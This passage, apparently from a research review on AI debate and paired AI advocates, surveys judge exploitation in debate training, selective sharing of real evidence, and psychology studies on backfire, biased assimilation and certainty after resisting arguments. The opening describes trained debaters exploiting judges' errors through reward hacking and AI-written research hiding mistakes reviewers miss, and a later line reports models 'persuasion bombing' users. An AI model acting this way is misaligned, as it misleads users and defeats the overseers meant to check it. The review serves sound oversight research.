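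Even rare mistakes can matter if a debater can choose where the argument goes. Suppose a judge is consistently wrong about 1 percent of questions, scattered at random, and a debater can structure its case in 100 ways that each end on a different question. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them ends on a question she gets wrong. A debater trained to win does not need to understand her weaknesses, because its training will reward whatever exploits them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, concluded from experiments with AI judges that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern that training would concentrate the mistakes in AI-written research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

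*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes letting the critic overrule the judge on a small share of questions. The advocate for a claim can then win only with an argument that would hold up even if the judge were wrong on that many questions. This protects against false claims but gives the critic a powerful way to block true ones. If the critic could overrule the judge on 1 percent of all the questions people ask, it could do so on every question about one particular vaccine. A commenter on the post made a similar objection about questions on a single computer program.

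### Misleading people with real results

An advocate can also create doubt without saying anything false. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) modeled this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, motivated by the tobacco industry's promotion of favorable research. In their model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows at first whether it is better or worse. In each round, the scientists who favor the new treatment test it, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule on the results they see. Policymakers start out skeptical of the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly. Under many conditions, the scientists correctly settle on the new treatment while the policymakers become nearly certain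 that it is worse.

Suppose the new treatment works 55 percent of the time and twenty scientists each test it on ten patients. Fewer than five patients will recover in about 26 percent of these trials, so the propagandist will have about five misleading results to forward. Consider a policymaker who gives the new treatment a 25 percent chance of being better and hears directly from ten of the scientists. In a typical round, the ten scientists' results multiply her odds by about 7, but the results the propagandist forwards multiply them by about 0.04, so her estimate falls to about 9 percent. If she heard from all twenty scientists, it would rise to about 43 percent despite the propagandist.

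The policymaker mistakenly treats the results the propagandist forwards as a fair sample, and she counts some of them twice because the scientists have already told her about them. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became less effective, particularly against policymakers who heard from many scientists, but the overall pattern remained. A policymaker who understood what the propagandist was doing could discount its messages, although Weatherall's team warns that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources lead to lasting polarization.

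Larger studies make the propagandist's job harder. With the same treatment, about 13 percent of 100-patient trials would point the wrong way, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent of 1,000-patient trials. Having more scientists does not necessarily help, because if the policymaker still hears from the same number of scientists, the additional ones may mainly supply the propagandist with more misleading results. A propagandist with its own research budget does best to run many tiny studies and publish only the ones it likes. With enough money to treat 1,000 patients, it could run a separate study on each and publish the roughly 450 failures.

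Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly, and they never ended up more accurate than with two randomly chosen results. In the example above, one result for each side typically multiplies a policymaker's odds by about 1.1, compared with 1.5 for two random results. Paired AI advocates who each present one study would have much the same effect as this journalist.

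The model shows that selective sharing can mislead people who reason carefully about everything except how someone chose the evidence. It does not show how often this happens, and its policymakers cannot question the propagandist or hear from anyone trying to expose it.

### Rules that change who has the advantage

The burden of proof decides who wins when neither side can settle the matter. In prover-estimator debate, it falls on the advocate for the claim. Requiring the critic to name a specific error shifts the burden to the critic, which protects well-supported claims but also obfuscated arguments for false ones. If the critic finds no error, that should reassure a listener more when the critic is good at finding errors. Suppose a listener is 82 percent confident that an argument is sound. If the critic would find 80 percent of serious errors and finds none, her confidence should rise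 to about 96 percent. If the critic would find only 5 percent of them, her confidence should stay at about 83 percent. An AI company could help by measuring how often its critic finds errors planted in sound arguments and telling users the result.

Longer debates can help either side. An honest debater sometimes needs several exchanges to trace a disagreement to something the judge can check, but errors are harder to find in a longer argument. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, limits of up to 150 words stopped debaters from exploiting the judge, but they also kept critics from explaining subtle errors. Equal limits can also distort the evidence. In a round of the drug example, about ten trials would favor the new treatment, five would count against it and five would be ties. If each advocate could present every result that helped its side, the listener would see twice as many favorable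 results as unfavorable ones, but if each could present only three, she would see equal numbers.

Checkable sources make it harder to invent evidence, which is why the pixels in the image games helped the honest player. Such sources protect much less against selective sharing, because every study the propagandist forwards is real and would pass a citation check. The listener needs to know how many studies exist and what the others found to detect the selection. An opposing advocate could tell her if it has access to the full record and she has some way to confirm the count.

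## Laboratory experiments on whether counterarguments harden beliefs

An AI advocate could find the flaw in a bad argument and still fail if people react to criticism by holding their view more firmly. Researchers have tested for this since the 1970s, but people who cite the results often treat three different claims as one. The first is that people rate evidence more highly when they agree with it. The second is that opposing evidence changes their views less than it should. The third and most alarming, known as backfire, is that opposing evidence strengthens the belief it contradicts. An opposing AI could still do some good if only the first two were true, but backfire would make it harmful to the people who most need correcting.

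### The death penalty experiment

In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper published the experiment behind most later research on biased assimilation. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether the death penalty deters murder. One study compared neighboring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that students could not favor a finding just because they liked the method.

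Students first saw only a study's result and said how far it had changed their views. They then read how the study worked, what critics said about it and how its authors replied. Critics of the neighboring-states study, for example, objected that ten other pairs of states might have shown the opposite, and the authors answered that they had tried ten other pairs and found much the same. The students rated the study, explained their ratings in writing, and said again how far their views had changed. They gave their ratings and reported changes on scales from −8 to 8. In the table, a positive change is a move toward supporting capital punishment.

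| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change after the result alone: deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Reported change after the result alone: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Reported change after the full details: deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Reported change after the full details: no deterrence | 0.7 | −0.8 |

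Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points toward it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points away from it. Lord and colleagues concluded that social science research "will frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate."

After seeing only a result, both groups of students said they had shifted their views toward the position it supported. They reported backfire only after reading the details, the criticisms and the replies. AI debate consists largely of criticisms and replies, so if the students described their reactions accurately, this would be a reason to worry about using paired advocates.

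### What people say about their own views

Students who say their views have shifted may not have changed them. A student who has just explained why one study is better may say she has moved toward its conclusion when she only means that she approves of the study. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies using essays on two controversial issues. They again found substantial biased assimilation, and they found polarization on capital punishment when people reported their own change. But *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports that no replication comparing people's views before and after reading has found the two sides moving apart.

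Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that reading mixed evidence does make some people more extreme, but that this is infrequent. They distinguished it from forming a moderate opinion after starting out neutral, which also moves a person away from the middle but doesn't harden an existing view.

The original experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock repeated it online with 118 people and got nearly the same results. Supporters and opponents each preferred the study they agreed with, and the two groups reported moving 2.6 and 3.1 points in opposite directions. Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other people with equally firm views to different pairs of studies, including an inconclusive pair. Among both supporters and opponents, those who read the conflicting studies believed in deterrence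 about 0.3 points more, on a seven-point scale, than those who read the inconclusive ones, though only the opponents' difference was statistically significant. This suggests that the conflicting studies, if anything, moved both groups slightly in the same direction, even though the groups reported moving apart.

Another of their experiments was a little more like a debate. They showed 1,169 people two videos about the minimum wage, either both for raising it, both against, or one of each. A control group watched two videos about mundane legal requirements. People who saw one video from each side named a minimum wage about 50 cents higher than the control group, and this was roughly true whether they had initially favored an increase, opposed it or been in between. The videos mentioned specific amounts, which may have pulled everyone's answers upward.

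This is some of the most relevant evidence for paired advocates, and it is mostly reassuring. The exception is the pairing of former labor secretary Robert Reich with the economist Antony Davies, where individual answers were significantly more spread out than in the control group (the standard deviation of the preferred wage was $4.28, against $2.77). Backfire could have caused this, but so could some people moving much further than others in the same direction.

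### Where the "backfire effect" came from

The term became popular through a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, which reported five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Students read a realistic news article in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some, chosen at random, also read a correction. In one article, President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war in words that could suggest Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction. The correction described an official report that found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 64 percent of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. Among everyone else, the correction reduced agreement from 22 to 13 percent. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue had a similar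 effect. Among conservatives, 67 percent of those who read it agreed with the claim, compared with 36 percent of those who did not.

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue hard against an unwelcome fact may end up with more reasons in mind for their old view than they started with. Chance is a more plausible explanation than regression to the mean. Only 33 conservatives took part in the first Iraq experiment, so different answers from four or five of them would have erased the gap. Regression to the mean is not an obvious explanation because Nyhan and Reifler compared randomly assigned groups and asked for beliefs only once.

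The results were also inconsistent. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simplified version of the Iraq experiment a few months later, the correction worked on conservatives. They wondered whether conservatives had come to care less about the war. The correction still failed among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them in the sample. In another of the experiments, a correction about stem cell research persuaded conservatives and moderates but had no significant effect on liberals, which is resistance rather than backfire. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, points out that two of the five experiments showed backfire and three did not, although journalists often wrote as if corrections generally made misperceptions worse.

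### The search for backfire on other issues

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same reaction on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 polarized issues, chosen because backfire should be most likely there, and found no backfire on any of them. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives.

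These experiments come fairly close to testing whether to add a second AI, because they measured the effect of adding a correction. Participants read a misleading statement from a politician, and some then read a correction of it. However, the politician never got to respond.

Guess and Coppock designed their experiments to detect backfire, which they call backlash. Besides the minimum wage videos, they tested evidence about gun control on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. They did this in June 2016, soon after a gunman killed dozens of people at a nightclub in Orlando, when people might be most expected to harden their views. Among those who already supported stricter laws, evidence that such laws do not work reduced support from 93 percent to about 85 percent. Evidence on either side had no significant effect on opponents of stricter laws, or on anyone's answers about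 specific gun policies.

The death penalty experiment had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*. People who read two studies supporting deterrence believed in it about one point more on the seven-point scale than people who read two studies against it. This held whichever side they had started on. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects went in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was tiny. These are averages, so a few people could still have backfired. Guess and Coppock looked for such people among those with the most extreme views, the strongest party loyalties and the most interest in the issue, and found no sign of them.

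Other researchers have reported backfire, but usually in one subgroup of a sample, and the subgroup differs between studies. The 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues lists cases among people worried about vaccine side effects, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. If a researcher checks enough subgroups, one will probably appear to backfire by chance. Another researcher repeated the vaccine experiment with identical methods and did not find the effect.

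Backfire also appears more often when beliefs are measured less reliably. In the review, it turned up in 37 percent of results based on a single survey question, but in only 8 percent of those that combined several questions. In the later experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, corrections seemed to backfire more for false claims that people rated inconsistently even without a correction. This inconsistency accounted for 37 percent of the variation in apparent backfire in one experiment and 53 percent in the other. Claims that participants considered important or believed strongly were no more likely to backfire, although the usual explanation for backfire is that people defend such beliefs. Inconsistent answers need not be pure measurement error, since some people may have no settled opinion about, say, whether Marmite contains meat.

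Nyhan himself now considers backfire "extremely rare in practice." He and Reifler later found, with Wood and Porter, that a correction to Donald Trump's claims about crime made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both presidential candidates. *Processing political misinformation* (2017), an earlier pair of experiments, also found no backfire.

More recent work gives more reason to worry about misplaced suspicion than about hardened beliefs. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) tested short videos that teach people to spot manipulation. The side effects were mostly small and depended on the context, but some viewers became worse at recognizing honest content or less confident that they could detect manipulation. *From emergence to amplification* (2026), a review of ways to counter health misinformation, describes two earlier reviews that found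 no risk of backfire, and research suggesting that fact-checks and media literacy tips can make people more suspicious of both true and false information. This work covers warnings and corrections rather than opposing arguments, but a person who watches two AIs accuse each other of misleading her might react similarly.

### How far people should move

Biased assimilation is much better established than backfire. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) showed how it happens. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. Yet people can call a study poor and still be influenced by it, as the participants in Guess and Coppock's replication apparently were. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue that polarization can be reasonable, and some biased assimilation may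 be too.

Whether people change their beliefs too little is harder to judge, because a researcher must first know how much they should change them. Suppose two people read a study that is three times as likely to appear if a claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.5 should drop to 0.25, while someone who started at 0.95 should drop only to about 0.86. The second person moves about 9 percentage points instead of 25, and a researcher could easily mistake this for stubbornness.

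People can also accept a fact without changing their opinion. In the death penalty experiment, both supporters and opponents changed their beliefs about deterrence by about a point, but support for the death penalty changed by only 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Someone who thinks executions are morally wrong can accept that they prevent murders and still oppose them. According to Nyhan, people also fit new facts to their politics by changing whom they blame for those facts.

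The best evidence that people change their beliefs too little comes from corrections of plainly false claims, where the right answer is known. These corrections usually undo only part of misinformation's effect on beliefs, even when researchers measure beliefs immediately afterward. Party loyalty plays some role. In a 2016 interview with Poynter, a journalism organization, Wood and Porter said that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side, though most people moved at least partway toward the correction whatever their politics. A person whose view doesn't change may still become more or less sure of it, but most of these experiments did not measure certainty separately.

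### What a short survey leaves out

In most of these experiments, people read one or two short texts and answered questions within minutes. Guess and Coppock checked again at least ten days later in two experiments, and in both the effects were weaker but still detectable. Outside an experiment, though, people may hear a false claim repeatedly from politicians they trust. More Americans believed that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 belief had fallen back to its earlier level. Nyhan thinks that fading effects and repeated messages from political leaders explain lasting false beliefs much better than backfire does. On his account, one session with a pair of AI advocates might correct someone's belief for a few weeks, but other things she hears could then undo the correction.

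Participants also read whatever the researcher gives them. Outside the lab, among Americans who read an untrustworthy website's article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3 percent also read the fact-check in the weeks before the 2016 election. An AI tool that shows both sides by default could reach people who would never look for a correction. A tool that people have to seek out would probably attract those already willing to hear the other side.

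Anonymous surveys also involve little social pressure, since nobody insults the participant and no friends are watching to see whether she gives in. Guess and Coppock speculate that people might move apart where opponents routinely insult each other, but leave the question to future research. Participants may also try to please the researcher. In the one study in the Swire-Thompson review that asked participants to guess its purpose, nearly all guessed correctly, and people who know that a study is about changing beliefs may be reluctant to admit that theirs moved in the wrong direction. However, Guess and Coppock cite several studies that found surprisingly little evidence of participants trying to please researchers online.

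For paired advocates, the most important limitation of these experiments may be that participants had to defend their views alone. If Nyhan and Reifler were right, backfire happens when people think of enough counterarguments, which takes effort and some knowledge. An AI assigned to a person's side would supply those counterarguments, including ones the person would never have thought of. The minimum wage videos presented arguments for both sides without polarizing viewers, but neither presenter answered the other or responded to the viewer's objections, as a chatbot can.

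## Experiments on certainty after people resist an argument

Persuasion researchers long treated an argument as a failure if it didn't change people's opinions, and they rarely asked whether it had changed how sure people were. In 2002, the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty reported that a failed attempt at persuasion can make people more certain of the view it attacked. Unlike backfire, this can happen without any change in opinion.

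### Surviving a strong attack

Tormala and Petty describe their experiments in a chapter of *Resistance and Persuasion*, edited by Knowles and Linn (2004). They told undergraduates that their university might make seniors pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The students read a message that argued, among other things, that the exam would raise grades and starting salaries, and were asked to list counterarguments. They then rated their opinion of the exam and how certain they were of it.

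Everyone who got the message read the same text. Some believed it contained the university's strongest arguments, while others believed its arguments were weak. A control group heard about the exam but read an unrelated article and listed no counterarguments.

| Average rating | No message | Message labeled weak | Message labeled strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: opinion | 4.82 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
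| First experiment: certainty | 5.10 | 4.33 | 6.16 |
| Second experiment: opinion | 4.68 | 4.96 | 4.81 |
| Second experiment: certainty | 4.83 | 4.78 | 5.39 |

Average opinions barely differed between the groups, so the message had persuaded few people, if any. Certainty was higher only among students who thought they had faced the strong case. Their certainty exceeded the control group's by about 0.57 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, which is moderate at best. The dip in certainty in the "weak" group in the first experiment was not statistically significant.

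Tormala and Petty propose that people notice themselves resisting an argument and draw a conclusion from it. A student who resists a strong argument may infer that her opinion must be right. Resisting a weak one gives her little reason to think so, because a weak argument might not have changed even a mistaken opinion. Consistent with this explanation, students who thought the message was strong felt they had answered it more successfully, although the two groups' counterarguments did not differ in number, quality or focus. In another experiment, certainty rose only among students the researchers had led to believe they had resisted. Later experiments found the increase only when the message came from an expert and mainly when people thought about it carefully.

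This reasoning can be sound, because if a capable critic can raise only weak objections to a claim, that is evidence for the claim. But the label was arbitrary. A company that advertises its AI as the world's best debater would be applying a similar label, and users who resisted a poor argument from the AI might become more certain than they should be.

The added certainty also seemed to tie students' opinions more closely to their voting intentions and make those opinions harder to change. In the second experiment, the correlation between students' opinions and how they intended to vote on the exam was 0.89 in the "strong" group, 0.72 in the "weak" group and 0.68 in the control group. In a separate experiment, students read a second message with new arguments about 15 minutes after the first. Those who believed they had resisted a strong first message did not change their opinions significantly,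 while those who thought the first message was weak changed about as much as the control group. One failed attempt to correct a false belief could therefore make the next less likely to work.

The evidence that certainty protects opinions from change is weaker than psychologists often assume. DeAngelis (2012), in *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, argued that the studies usually cited for this claim do not properly test it. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, describe mixed evidence on whether certainty makes opinions more stable over time. One possible reason is that certainty strengthens one-sided attitudes but weakens ambivalent ones, as *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) found. A person who has just heard two good advocates argue opposite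 sides may well be ambivalent, so making her more certain might make her opinion easier to change.

### Defending a view badly

People can also keep an opinion but become less certain of it. In a first test of this, which the chapter in Knowles and Linn also describes, students rated their opinion and certainty before and after reading the exam message. As they typed their counterarguments, a computer appeared to compare them with those of earlier students. It then told each student, at random, that their counterarguments were strong or weak.

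Students who heard that their counterarguments were weak became less certain of their opinions, though they didn't change them. The other students also kept their opinions, and their certainty stayed at about 7 on a nine-point scale, which left little room for an increase. In 2006, Tormala, Clarkson and Petty published four experiments on this effect. People who thought they had resisted an argument badly became less certain and were more easily persuaded by the next message.

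The evidence that this loss of confidence affects behavior is weaker. In the first test, the correlation between students' opinions and the number of phone calls they offered to make about the exam was 0.42 among those told their counterarguments were strong and 0.16 among those told theirs were weak. The reported significance levels imply fewer than 30 students in each group, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

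Rucker and Petty (2004) studied people who tried to resist an extremely compelling message by looking for faults in it, found it hard to argue against, and changed their minds. These people ended up surer of their new opinion than people who had changed just as much after thinking about the message more objectively. Apparently, the fault-finders took their failure to find a good objection as a sign that there was none.

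This is a problem for the common advice to check an AI's argument for mistakes. If the flaw is well hidden, as in an obfuscated argument, a reader who searches hard for it and doesn't find it could become more confident in the false conclusion than a reader who never looked.

### Replications and a test during an election

*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer, 2023) repeated the main finding with new topics at another university. In the first experiment, 241 students who favored drug testing for welfare recipients read arguments against it, labeled as either the strongest or the weakest available. The students wrote down their thoughts, and a computer scored everyone 9 out of 10. Half were told that the score measured how well they had refuted the message, and the other half that it measured how well they had supported their own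 opinion.

Among students who thought they had refuted the message, average certainty was 7.0 if the message was labeled strong and 6.1 if it was labeled weak. Among those who thought they had supported their own opinion, the label made no significant difference (6.5 and 6.7). A second experiment, in which 287 students read about a proposal to have students work for their university, had the same pattern, but the difference among those who thought they had refuted the message was smaller (6.9 and 6.4). This difference is about 0.34 standard deviations, although the published text gives 0.53, the same figure as in the first experiment.

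Blankenship's team did not include a control group that read no message. Their results confirm that the label matters, but not that resisting a strong message makes people more certain than they were before. The apparent increase could partly reflect a drop in certainty among students who thought they had resisted a weak message. The evidence that an attack can raise certainty therefore comes mainly from Tormala and Petty's own experiments, which used students and mostly covered one topic.

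The clearest sign so far from outside the laboratory is a drop in certainty. In *Meta-Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion*, Vitriol, Lavine and Borgida surveyed 295 students three times around the 2012 American presidential election. At the start of the second survey, each student read a randomly assigned message attacking either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Students who knew and cared little about politics became less certain of their vote after reading an attack on their own candidate, while politically engaged students stayed about as certain as before.

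The engaged students also wrote more counterarguments, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the link between engagement and certainty. The evidence is statistically weak because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. The difference between students who read an attack on their own candidate and those who read an attack on the opponent would not have been significant under the more common two-tailed test.

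### Facing a strong AI opponent

If Tormala and Petty are right, the effect of a strong AI opponent on a person's certainty depends on how she thinks the argument went. A user who believes she defended her view well should become more certain, while one who keeps her view but couldn't answer the argument should become less certain. If she tried to find a flaw, failed and changed her mind, she may be especially sure of her new view. These are predictions, because nobody in these experiments argued with an AI.

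Losing an argument to a very good debater should lower a person's confidence only slightly. Suppose she is 90 percent confident in a claim and cannot answer an attack on it. If she is three times as likely to get stuck against an ordinary opponent when she is wrong as when she is right, her confidence should fall to 75 percent. Against an AI that argues far better than she does, she might get stuck 95 percent of the time when she is wrong and 90 percent of the time when she is right, so her confidence should fall only to about 89.5 percent. If she reacts to losing to the AI as she would to losing to an ordinary opponent, most of her new doubt is unwarranted.

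By the same numbers, successfully defending her view against the AI should raise her confidence to about 95 percent. But people sometimes misjudge whether they succeeded, and the students in these experiments were easily misled about how well they had argued.

Many users may not argue at all. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) summarizes studies by Tomaino and a colleague, Jung, on conversations about matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the person's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

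Tomaino traces this to a belief that an AI cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, many people said that AI cannot hold a real opinion or that its programming fixes its position, so they saw little point in arguing with it. This belief would be correct about paired AI advocates, since each always defends its assigned side. Users might therefore argue even less with them than with an ordinary chatbot. They would then have less chance to feel that they had defended their view successfully or to notice that they couldn't.

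These studies were about preferences with no right answer, and Tomaino's summary does not give the size of the effect. People may try harder to defend a political or religious belief than a favorite time to exercise.

Other research on how people react to an AI label is mixed. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work by Tormala and Lu that also found people more receptive to opposing messages if they thought an AI had written them. Tormala and Lu explain this differently, saying that people considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. An AI that openly argues for one side would probably lose some of this advantage. By contrast, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical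 of the arguments. Researchers writing in Tech Policy Press found little evidence that ChatGPT's persuasiveness depended on people knowing it was an AI.

MIT Sloan describes a pattern that researchers call "persuasion bombing," in which a language model responds with escalating arguments for its position when people check its work. A user who raised a good objection could come away feeling that she had lost the argument.

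### Whether a second AI could do the arguing

If people lose confidence because they have no answer, or give in because they don't bother to argue, a second AI on their side could supply answers and keep arguing when they would stop. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which gave people an advocate.

Ready-made rebuttals have made people more resistant to persuasion in some experiments but not in others. In Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien's *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion* (2002), people listened to a persuasive message and then copied out statements that fitted one of several ways of resisting it. Copying counterarguments did not make them more resistant. In the early 1960s, William McGuire tested health beliefs that students took for granted, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Showing students a refutation of an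 attack on one of these beliefs made them more resistant to later attacks, though less so if the later attacks used new arguments. Unlike a copied statement or a refutation written in advance, an AI could answer each new argument as it came up.

A helpful advocate might also keep people from losing confidence without making them more confident. In Tormala and Petty's account, people become surer after resisting an argument because they credit their success to being right. If an AI wrote the rebuttal, they could credit the AI's skill instead. The advocate's method may matter too. In the experiments by Blankenship and colleagues, people who thought they had only supported their own opinion were about equally certain whether they believed the attack was strong or weak. An advocate that listed reasons for the user's view without answering the other side might leave her just as confident after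 a strong attack as after a weak one.

The same help would be available to people who are wrong. A user who couldn't answer a sound argument against a false belief might begin to doubt that belief, but a fluent rebuttal from her own advocate could remove the doubt.

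## Field experiments that showed people the other side in daily life

Outside the laboratory, people may hear from the other side for weeks, often from politicians they already dislike. Resentment that doesn't show up after someone reads a single text could build over that time, though people can also scroll past opposing views. Researchers have tested this by changing what people see on social media and television and, most recently, in conversations with a chatbot. One of these experiments provides some of the best evidence that hearing the other side can harden people's views, but the later ones mostly found no hardening.

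### A month of opposing politicians on Twitter

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, studied Americans who called themselves Democrats or Republicans and visited Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017, a survey firm recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans, who rated their agreement with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers combined the answers into one score running from liberal to conservative. The ten answers were highly consistent (reliability 0.91, where 1 is perfect), so the score was probably less noisy than the single questions behind many reports of backfire.

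A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated Twitter account, or bot, for a month. They told the group that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would contain. Republicans got a liberal bot and Democrats got a conservative one. The bots drew their messages at random from 4,176 political accounts, including those of elected officials, opinion leaders, media organizations and nonprofit groups.

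About 65 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans agreed to follow a bot. To check that people were reading the messages, the researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly quizzes about them. The bots also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it just before the quiz, which asked people to identify the animal. Of those who followed a bot, about 62 percent could answer all the questions about the messages each week, and half could identify the animal.

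At the end of the month, everyone answered the ten policy questions again. The table shows how much the bots changed people's scores compared with people who received no offer. Positive numbers mean a shift toward more conservative views. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published test statistics.

| | Republicans (liberal bot) | Democrats (conservative bot) |
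|---|---|---|
| Everyone who got the offer | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) |
| Followed the bot all month | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33) | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.06) |
| Answered some quiz questions | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.53) | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.08) |
| Answered all quiz questions | 0.60 (0.14 to 1.06) | −0.14 (−0.51 to 0.23) |

The Republicans' shift was a backfire effect, and regression to the mean can't explain it because the comparison group was chosen at random. The Democrats' shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

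The lower rows cannot show that paying closer attention caused more hardening. Nobody knows which people in the comparison group would have done well on the quizzes, so the researchers had to attribute the whole effect to the attentive people. Of the 316 Republicans who got the offer, 53 (17 percent) answered everything correctly. Dividing the overall effect of 0.12 points by 0.17 gives about 0.7, close to the published 0.60. This method assumes that the bot had no effect on someone who followed it all month but missed a question. That is hard to believe, so 0.60 is probably too high. The more cautious estimate of 0.12 points is about 0.11 standard deviations, which is small.

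The party difference in the bot experiment is more credible because Bail's team had predicted beforehand that any backfire would be more common among conservatives, rather than finding the difference by searching through subgroups afterward. They had also registered the opposite prediction, that contact with the other side would reduce polarization, and found no sign that it did.

Bail and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that opposing views increase polarization in all settings. Most Americans did not use Twitter, the sample excluded independents and occasional users, and people might have ignored the messages without payment. The researchers also could not identify what caused the shift. Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to seeing more messages from women and from racial and ethnic minorities. They may also have reacted against elites, since the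 prominent figures the bots retweeted tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters.

Reading the bots' messages also differed from hearing a debate. The bots sent participants a stream of short messages that politicians and commentators had written for other audiences. Nobody responded to a participant's own reasons, and no advocate for the participant's side answered the messages one by one.

### News outlets instead of politicians

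In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 Facebook users through ads on the site in early 2018. Levy randomly offered some of them subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*, and others subscriptions to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*. The offer explained that subscribing could expose people to new perspectives, and nobody was paid to accept. About half subscribed to at least one outlet. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw, and they could read or ignore them.

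About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. Those who had been offered subscriptions to opposing outlets disliked the other party slightly less than those offered like-minded ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between their feelings toward their own party and the other party was 0.58 degrees smaller. Among people who subscribed because of the offer, it was 0.96 degrees smaller. For comparison, this gap grew by between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees among Americans from 1996 to 2016, depending on the survey sample. Political opinions did not detectably change, though the experiment was large enough to detect even a small shift.

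These figures compare two groups that both received offers, so part of the difference could come from friendly outlets making people more hostile. A comparison with people who received no offer suggests that the opposing outlets caused the difference. Levy advises caution about this comparison because people without an offer were more likely to complete the second survey.

In a 2019 draft, Levy suggested why feelings might improve while opinions stay the same. Suppose a voter judges a pollution rule 90 percent by its effect on jobs and 10 percent by its effect on health, while the other party does the reverse. She then reads that the health benefits are five points greater on a ten-point scale than she thought. Her own support for the rule should rise by only 0.5 points, but the support she expects from the other party should rise by 4.5. She still disagrees with the party, but its position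 makes more sense to her. If paired AI advocates had this effect, a researcher who measured only whether users changed their minds would miss it.

The same draft estimates that seeing equal amounts of news from each side on Facebook would shrink the gap in feelings by 3.76 degrees, almost as much as the lower estimate of its growth since 1996. This is a rough extrapolation from a two-month effect, and it doesn't account for how news outlets and other users might respond.

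People were willing to look at opposing news when it was easy to find. They visited the websites of the outlets they had been offered, even opposing ones. But Facebook's algorithm showed subscribers fewer posts from opposing outlets than from ones that matched their politics. An AI product that adapts to what its users seem to enjoy could likewise show them less and less of the opposing advocate.

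### Stronger doses

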